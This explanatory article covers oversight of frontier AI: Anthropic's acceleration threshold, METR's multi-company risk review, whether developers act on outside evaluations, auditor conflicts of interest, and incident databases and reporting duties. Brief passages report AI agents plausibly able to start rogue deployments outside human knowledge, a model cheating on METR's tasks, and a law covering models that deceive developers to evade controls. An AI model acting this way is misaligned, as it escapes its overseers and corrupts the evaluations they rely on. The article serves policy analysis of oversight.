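Investors heard about the threshold before any such report came out. On 2 November, Anthropic warned in an amended share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 10 November, it announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

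Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the Mythos 5.2 card that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies when Anthropic either observes a doubling or expects one. There is good reason for this rule, since benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the research has happened, and a company that waited for proof would always act late.

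But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see what it is based on. Forecasts for future models were among the material that Anthropic had removed from METR's report. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when it expects it.

Outsiders cannot tell whether METR influenced Anthropic's decision. The change came five days after METR's report, but Anthropic had called the threshold imminent three days before the report came out, and it gave its own expectations as the reason for the decision. METR may have influenced Anthropic before publishing anything, because Anthropic's staff had been discussing the data with METR for weeks.

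On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that quotes from his essay, adds that Anthropic now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a restriction of 60 to 90 days.

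### Four developers in one assessment

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered AI agents that these companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to internal models, along with information about how it used and monitored AI and how quickly its models were improving. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that the companies had no right to veto. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

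METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

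### How companies respond to findings

A review makes a system safer only if somebody acts on it. In a November 2026 paper from Harvard University's Belfer Center, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure how often companies act on such reviews.

The team collected reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings down in stages:

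| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in them | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific, proportionate response on public record | 154 (86.0%) |

The team included a finding in the 211 only if it rested on empirical evidence and concerned a model or developer they could identify. They sensibly used the developers' own published safety frameworks to judge whether it was a credible hazard, since a company can't easily dismiss a problem that its own framework treats as serious. The team also set the criteria for significant risk in advance, which left less room to pick findings that companies had ignored.

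A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. Thanking the researchers and promising to look into the problem would not count, nor would fixing it completely without mentioning who had found it.

That leaves 25 significant findings (14%) with a qualifying response. Companies may still have acted on some of the other 154. Developers often fix weaknesses without announcing it, sometimes because a description of the fix would help attackers. They may also include several fixes in a new model without listing the source of each one. Companies may also have had little time to respond to problems that researchers reported late in the period.

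The estimated response rate depends on how often companies publicly credit outsiders when they fix something. If they do so for every fix, the 25 documented cases mean they dealt with 14% of the significant findings. If they do so for half of their fixes, those cases imply about 50 fixes, or 28%. If they do so for only one in five, the cases imply about 125 fixes, or 70%. Nobody knows which estimate is closest, so the remaining 86% of findings lack public evidence of a response, which does not establish negligence. The Belfer Center team concludes only that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently in a way that others can attribute and verify.

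The study still gives reason to doubt that outside evaluations keep companies in check. A reader who learns of a serious flaw in a model usually can't find out whether the company fixed it. Even when a company has responded publicly, its fix might not work. For example, the researchers who found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

Governments did little to fill the gap. The team found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. The team compares this with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings, fix the problems and let someone verify the result. Casper has long argued for stronger outside scrutiny, but the recommendation follows fairly directly from the data. If companies had to answer every serious finding,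 at least to a regulator, people would no longer have to guess what a company's silence meant.

### Corrections and confirmations

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion in its May review of the report, but found that the report's evidence didn't establish it.

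Much of METR's criticism concerned a staff survey about the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in its own research that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could do all of the work. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of progress. By August the company was using such indicators in its risk report, although it may have planned to do so anyway.

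METR checked parts of Anthropic's reasoning that the public would have struggled to check, and twice found that the company had presented its evidence poorly. In February, METR thought Anthropic's conclusion was true but its argument was weak. In August, METR found that Anthropic's public wording made the acceleration sound smaller than the private figures suggested. Neither error changed METR's view that the risk at the time was low.

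METR's agreement carries some weight because its reviewers did not agree automatically. They wrote that they would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if they had to rely on its February evidence alone. They accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

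## Who pays and appoints the auditor

METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, so it could criticise Anthropic's evidence without losing a fee. Most auditors are less independent. In accounting, food safety and many other fields, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it the next year. This gives the auditor a conflict of interest, because it may lose a client by writing the report that would help the public most.

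### How findings become biased without a lie

An auditor's report can be accurate and still mislead, because the client influences what the auditor examines. If a developer pays only for tests of its model's hacking skills, the report won't cover whether staff follow the safety policy, and a hurried reader may think the whole company passed. An auditor hoping for another contract also has a reason to accept the gentler of two accurate phrases, such as "below 2" instead of "roughly 2" for Anthropic's research speed-up.

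A client can also shop around among honest auditors. Suppose a company sounds out three auditors before signing a contract, and each has an independent 80% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one would miss it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A company that can identify and hire an auditor who would miss the flaw can therefore hide it almost half the time.

Auditors who rely on repeat business can lose money by being candid. Suppose a critical report would lose an auditor a client worth $1 million a year for five years. If investigators have a 10% chance of tracing a later failure to a lenient report, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to make the critical report more profitable. Real penalties can be far smaller. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, gives the example of the failed cryptocurrency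 exchange FTX, whose accountants faced a fine of $745,000.

Auditors may have other ties to a client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that assessors who used to work for an AI company may still own shares in it, and that others may hope for a job there. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. But he also thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, so the close contact that helps them learn about a company may also make them more sympathetic to it.

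### Enron and the credit-rating agencies

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Its reputation suffered and its customers left after Enron collapsed, but by then Enron's employees had lost their jobs and pensions. Scholl adds that governments have since chosen not to destroy large accounting firms because they worry about how few would be left.

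Before the 2008 financial crash, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade packages of loans. A bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to a more compliant agency. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies suggesting that fees affected the grades. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged such packages more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

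Neither study assigned the source of payment at random, so something else could explain part of the difference. Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment that assigned it at random.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire certified auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, no audit firm could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

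Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
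4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of those plants too.

The old system mostly gave false reassurance. Auditors reported only 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. Auditors also reported suspiciously many readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading would attract little attention.

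| Result | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors' pass rate exceeded the re-checks', all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at plants they had been assigned to. Since these were the same firms, the difference can't be explained by better auditors joining the scheme.

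Under the new system, a pass was stronger evidence that a reading was within the limit. At plants that hired their own auditors, re-checks found 44.3% of readings over the limit. If auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, they passed about 65% of those over it (28.8 / 44.3), so a pass was only about 1.5 times as likely for a reading within the limit as for one over it. Under the new system, they passed about 14% of readings over the limit, and this likelihood ratio rose to about 7.

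About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

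The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was just above the limit.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the extra money without reporting more accurately. The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with auditors.

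### What carries over to AI

The lesson about who appoints and pays the auditor is the easiest to apply to AI. AI developers choose their outside evaluators, as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors, and can stop inviting a critical one. Assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund would remove much of that power, whatever the auditors were measuring.

The re-checks are harder to copy in AI. In Gujarat, two teams could take the same reading at the same chimney within a fortnight, and the law set the limit. AI has no such agreed measure. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. Two audit teams could have honestly reported those different figures. A bonus for agreeing with the second team might even lead auditors to use the most common method instead of the best one.

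Re-checks would work badly for a judgement that catastrophic risk is "low", but better for narrower facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it lists, whether repeating a test on the same model gives the published score, and whether staff followed the written procedure.

Random assignment also requires enough auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the experiment, and each visit took about a day. An AI auditor may need weeks to learn a developer's systems and will see valuable secrets while doing so. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to spend time learning a client's books, and these would make sense for AI audits too. But more truthful audits would have less effect than they did in Gujarat if AI companies could still ignore serious findings.

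### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to have an independent auditor, whom the employer picks and pays, check the tools every year for race and sex bias. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants.

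The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects at the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. This ratio is much better defined than the danger of a frontier model, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave it to the auditor or a standards body to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

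*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a motivated job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

Nobody can say how many of the other 373 employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules the others, so two employers with the same software can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

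The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, had ratios below that. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, so an employer's lawyers might reasonably prefer to risk the city's fine of $500 to $1,500 a day than post a low ratio.

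New York City did little to find employers that disclosed nothing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city's consumer department had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

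According to Employsome, a vendor's website, the city department that enforces Local Law 144 surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Three quarters of test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt on the blog of a firm that performs the audits the law requires.

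Gujarat's reforms would have fixed only part of this problem. Randomly assigning auditors doesn't help when an employer declares itself exempt and never hires one, and the public can't learn from an honest audit if the employer hides the report. The city could have decided which employers were covered and had auditors send their reports to a public register. It set up no register and left employers to post the reports on their own websites.

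### What AI developers have to do now

Illinois SB 315 mandates outside evaluations of AI companies, which NPR overlooked when it reported in September 2026 that no law required them. NPR also describes outside evaluation under the EU's AI Act as a recommendation. But developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice need an independent assessment in situations the code specifies, according to Koivula and Tlaie.

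Two California bills introduced in 2025 would regulate AI auditing but would not make developers pay for audits. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers that sought a certificate some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state, and would give the public a way to report auditor misconduct.

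The broadest American pledge to use outside auditors is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody has settled how to fund these evaluators, what access they will get or who they will report to. A company could apparently choose its own auditor, replace it after a bad report and still keep the pledge.

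Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, announced in mid-September, was the consulting firm Accenture, which also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Andersen's consulting work for Enron created the same kind of conflict of interest. The conflict doesn't show that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic leniently, but neither Anthropic nor Accenture addressed it in their press releases about the evaluation.

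### Whether licensed private verifiers would help

Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, wants governments to create a market in verification. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed something similar in 2023. As Scholl describes the idea, the government sets standards for the outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers join voluntarily, and certification partly protects them from some kinds of lawsuit. A verifier that doesn't secure the required outcomes can lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers can also penalise developers.

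Competing verifiers would have a reason to invent better tests, while a government that wrote its own tests into law might struggle to keep them up to date. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also argues that the arrangement would separate factual questions about safety from political decisions about what to do. Verifiers would also have a licence to protect, unlike evaluators working under private contracts.

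Scholl thinks competition would favor less strict verifiers, because developers choose the verifier and would pick whichever one met the government's minimum most quickly and cheaply. The government certified the credit-rating agencies too. Agencies lost business immediately if they refused to give top grades, while the penalties for giving them came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Customers may not demand stricter checks either. Someone who buys a building wants a strict fire inspection because a fire could destroy what they paid for, but much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it.

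The objection is strong as long as developers choose the verifier. Scholl considers assigning verifiers at random, as some proposed for rating agencies, but thinks this would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. That goes too far, because Gujarat's auditors could still earn more by being accurate even though they couldn't compete for clients under the new system. A regulator could likewise assign verifiers at random and give more work to those whose findings held up.

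However, the regulator would need a way to tell which verifiers' findings had proved correct, and a few years without a disaster would be weak evidence of that. It would have to judge the verifiers' methods instead, perhaps by planting flaws in test models and seeing who found them.

Another remedy is to make the verifier share the losses. After a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a boiler inspection association, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. Koivula and Tlaie say the association also insured the boilers, so a careless inspection could presumably cost it money. This could work for ordinary damage from AI, but no verifier could pay for a catastrophe. Governments could also ban verifiers from selling consulting to the companies they check, and fund the verifiers through a levy on all developers.

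### Who pays METR, and how few auditors there are

METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest by refusing money from AI companies. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR doesn't take money from the companies' employees either, and that in August it announced it had raised $71 million in six months. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and groups linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI.

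Auditors that depend on donors face a different risk, because people who fear AI may prefer to fund alarming findings. Others suspect METR of being too close to Anthropic. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned its links to people and investors connected with the company. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't clearly support either suspicion, because METR criticised the company's evidence but agreed that the risk was low.

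METR also depends on companies for things that donors can't buy. The companies give it unreleased models and free computing, and METR has acknowledged, in a statement quoted by NPR, that this gives it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". A company that dislikes a review can't cut METR's fee, but it can decline to invite METR back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and that the law should require outside evaluations and set how extensive they are. A legal right of access would make METR less dependent on the companies it reviews, much as the central fund did for Gujarat's auditors.

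Funding alone won't produce enough auditors. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that METR had 20 employees in March 2024. METR has grown since, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in 2026 that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

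Because of this shortage, strict independence rules also have drawbacks. OpenAI's four embedded assessors each cover a different subject, so a regulator assigning auditors at random might find only one or two candidates for some of the work. A rule against past ties to any developer would exclude some of the people who best understand how these companies work. METR's staff, for example, include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

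## Incident reports and what they leave out

Incident reports record what systems did in real use, which tests and audits can only try to predict. One confirmed case refutes a developer's claim that its chatbot never encourages self-harm, but a claim about a rate is harder to refute. A company that claims fewer than one serious crash per 10 million miles could still be right after one such crash in 50 million miles.

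It is much harder to learn anything from a lack of incidents. The number of reports to expect depends on three things:

expected reports = amount of use × harm rate × chance that a harm gets reported

A short list of incidents may mean that the system is safe, that few people use it, or that most harms go unreported. If a system causes 100 serious harms in a year and each has a 1% chance of reaching a public list, there is about a 37% chance that the list stays empty (0.99^100). If each had a 50% chance, an empty list would be practically impossible. A low number of reports supports a safety claim only if people know how much the system was used and how likely they were to hear of a harm.

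### From an event to a public record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of filters between a harm and a public database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and record it. The record then has to reach someone willing to report it, and the report has to be picked up for the database and accepted as an incident.

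In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The incident was easy to notice and report because the injuries were immediate, officials blamed a robot, and it made a good news story. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such events with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each applicant sees only their own refusal and may not know that a model was involved. The lender has no reason to publicise the pattern, and may replace the model before anyone finds it.

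Some harms are lost at each step between occurring and being recorded, and the losses compound. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harms, people notice half of them and trace 40% of those to AI, someone reports a quarter of the traced harms, and a database records a fifth of the reports. Only 10 harms reach the public. If reporting then doubles because journalists have become more interested in AI, the database will show 20, although the number of harms hasn't changed.

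Incident reports are especially likely to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. None of its records contains a child's own account, because journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms wrote them all.

Companies seldom fill these gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with what the companies involved had told American investors. It covered 1,901 incidents for which a company's filings were available from both before and after. The companies reported fewer than 2% of these incidents, and half of them involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed in either set of filings. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but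 for only 2% of social harms such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

Securities law protects only investors, so these gaps don't show that the companies broke it. Language models did most of the classification, though a human coder agreed closely with them on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

### The main collections

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, relies on volunteers who submit mostly news articles. Editors group the articles into incidents. The database covers "harms or near harms", so an event can qualify even if nobody was hurt.

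The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects news automatically and uses language models to sort it. The monitor counts both incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. One hazard it recorded, on 2 December 2026, was a set of interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI might wipe out humanity.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and adds labels for cause, type of harm and severity, so the tracker is not a separate third collection.

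| Collection | Latest public figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,828 (mid-November 2026) | The highest incident number on its front page, which may differ slightly from the number of entries |
| OECD monitor | About 19,565 (early December 2026) | Incidents and hazards together |
| MIT tracker | 1,600 (mid-November 2026) | Incidents from the AI Incident Database, with added labels |

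The OECD's figure is more than ten times the AI Incident Database's, but it isn't a count of separate harms. When Mengesha and colleagues checked the OECD's monitor in 2026, 5,312 of its 14,530 entries were hazards. The monitor also tends to split one event into several entries, because it groups articles only if they appear within about four days of each other. The researchers searched for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 entries, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

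Allmendinger and colleagues merged both databases with AIAAIC, another hand-curated collection, and removed hazards and duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. This is probably a better count of publicly reported harms than any of the three totals in the table, but it omits incidents that were never made public.

Severity is also hard to agree on. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claims that "severe" incidents are rising therefore depend a good deal on which person or model rates them.

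### Why a rising count can mislead

The AI Incident Database is growing faster than it was a year ago. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. The next two roundups covered 108 and 109, and the one for May to July 2026 covered 148. By mid-November the database had added up to 210 more.

Part of this growth comes from what the editors chose to look for. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database and writes the roundups, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched back through local press coverage. At least 15 of the 148 new entries came from that small country. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. He also told TIME that the longer-term rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

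Press attention and use tend to grow together, so they are hard to separate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that the bias may later reverse, because journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That would also happen if newspapers published more AI stories about stock prices and product launches, so it isn't evidence that AI has become safer.

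To distinguish greater use from greater danger, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought help with suicidal thoughts. Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Over the same period, the researchers estimated, relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and harmful ones from about 2.4 million to 4 million. On those estimates, the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%, although the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million.

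These estimates are rough. The researchers assumed that OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT, including its own grading of the answers, applied to every chatbot. When they allowed for error in their estimates, they gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, and about 10% that the harm rate had risen. The remaining probability covered results too close to classify either way. The exercise shows how misleading a raw count can be, but it isn't good evidence that chatbots have become safer.

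### Estimating what the lists miss

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many incidents are missing from both of two lists.

Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear on both. The first list contains 12 of the second list's 40 incidents, or 30%. If those 40 are a fair sample of all incidents, the first list has caught about 30% of the total:

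total ≈ (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the total could plausibly range from roughly 120 to 265 because of chance alone.

The most important assumption is that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists based on news reports violate it. Suppose 2,000 incidents happened and the press covered 200. One database picks up 30% of the covered incidents and the other picks up 20%, so they have 60 and 40 entries and share about 12. The formula gives 200, the number the press covered, and it would give the same answer if 20,000 incidents had happened and the press had still covered 200.

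The estimate falls further if both databases tend to include the same dramatic stories. With 24 shared incidents instead of 12, it drops to 100. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, so an estimate from those two would probably be too low. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker would be useless, because every incident in the tracker came from the database. Poor matching makes the estimate too high. If a researcher fails to recognise four of the 12 shared incidents, it rises from 200 to 300.

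A second list would help if it came from a different kind of source, such as insurance claims, hospital records or complaints to a regulator. These sources would still miss some of the same harms as the press, because people don't report harms they haven't noticed.

### Driverless cars, where someone counts the miles

Many of these problems don't arise with driverless cars. A crash is usually obvious, police already record crashes by human drivers, and companies know how far their cars have driven.

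Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The cars drove those miles with no one at the wheel, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% lower, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%.

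The authors all worked for Waymo and had to choose how to build the human benchmark. They used police records for the same areas, adjusted them for where the robotaxis drove, and added an estimate of the injury crashes that people never report to police. If that estimate is too high, Waymo's advantage on minor injuries looks too large. This error would affect the result for serious injuries less because police hear about most of those crashes, but that result is based on very few events.

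Outsiders can check much of the paper because the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued an order in June 2021 requiring companies that operate driverless cars to report crashes. The agency publishes the data with some details redacted. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. Waymo therefore can't choose which crashes count. Companies don't have to report mileage under the order, so the mileage used to calculate crash rates comes mainly from Waymo, although California separately requires mileage reports from robotaxi services.

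The paper can't establish whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to answer that. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need this many miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher:

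3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because researchers would need to observe roughly 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the same kind of claim about the injury rate as driving 275 million miles without a death would about the death rate.

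At the human rate, Waymo's 56.7 million miles would have produced about 0.6 deaths, so even a record of no deaths would have shown little about safety. Waymo has since announced more than 200 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about an 11% chance of driving 200 million miles without a death. One death would raise the mileage required from 275 million to about 435 million. These calculations also treat all miles as equivalent, though the company keeps changing its software and driving on new roads.

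### What Cruise left out

Crash reports are only as good as the information companies put in them. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They told journalists about the human driver's part and showed them video that ended before the dragging. In meetings with officials they tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but didn't point out the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive them.

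California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

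The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size, but losing the permits stopped its driverless service in California. The risk of a similar loss gives Waymo a strong reason to report accurately, which makes its crash data more credible than a voluntary statement. The case also shows that a database can include an incident but omit the most important fact about it. Someone who read only Cruise's first reports would have learned that a human driver started the collision, but not that the robotaxi then moved with a person underneath.

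### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Developers of general-purpose AI now have some duties to report incidents, but these cover far fewer events than the crash order does, and the public sees much less:

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services (for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police) | Anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 | Yes, since January 2026 |
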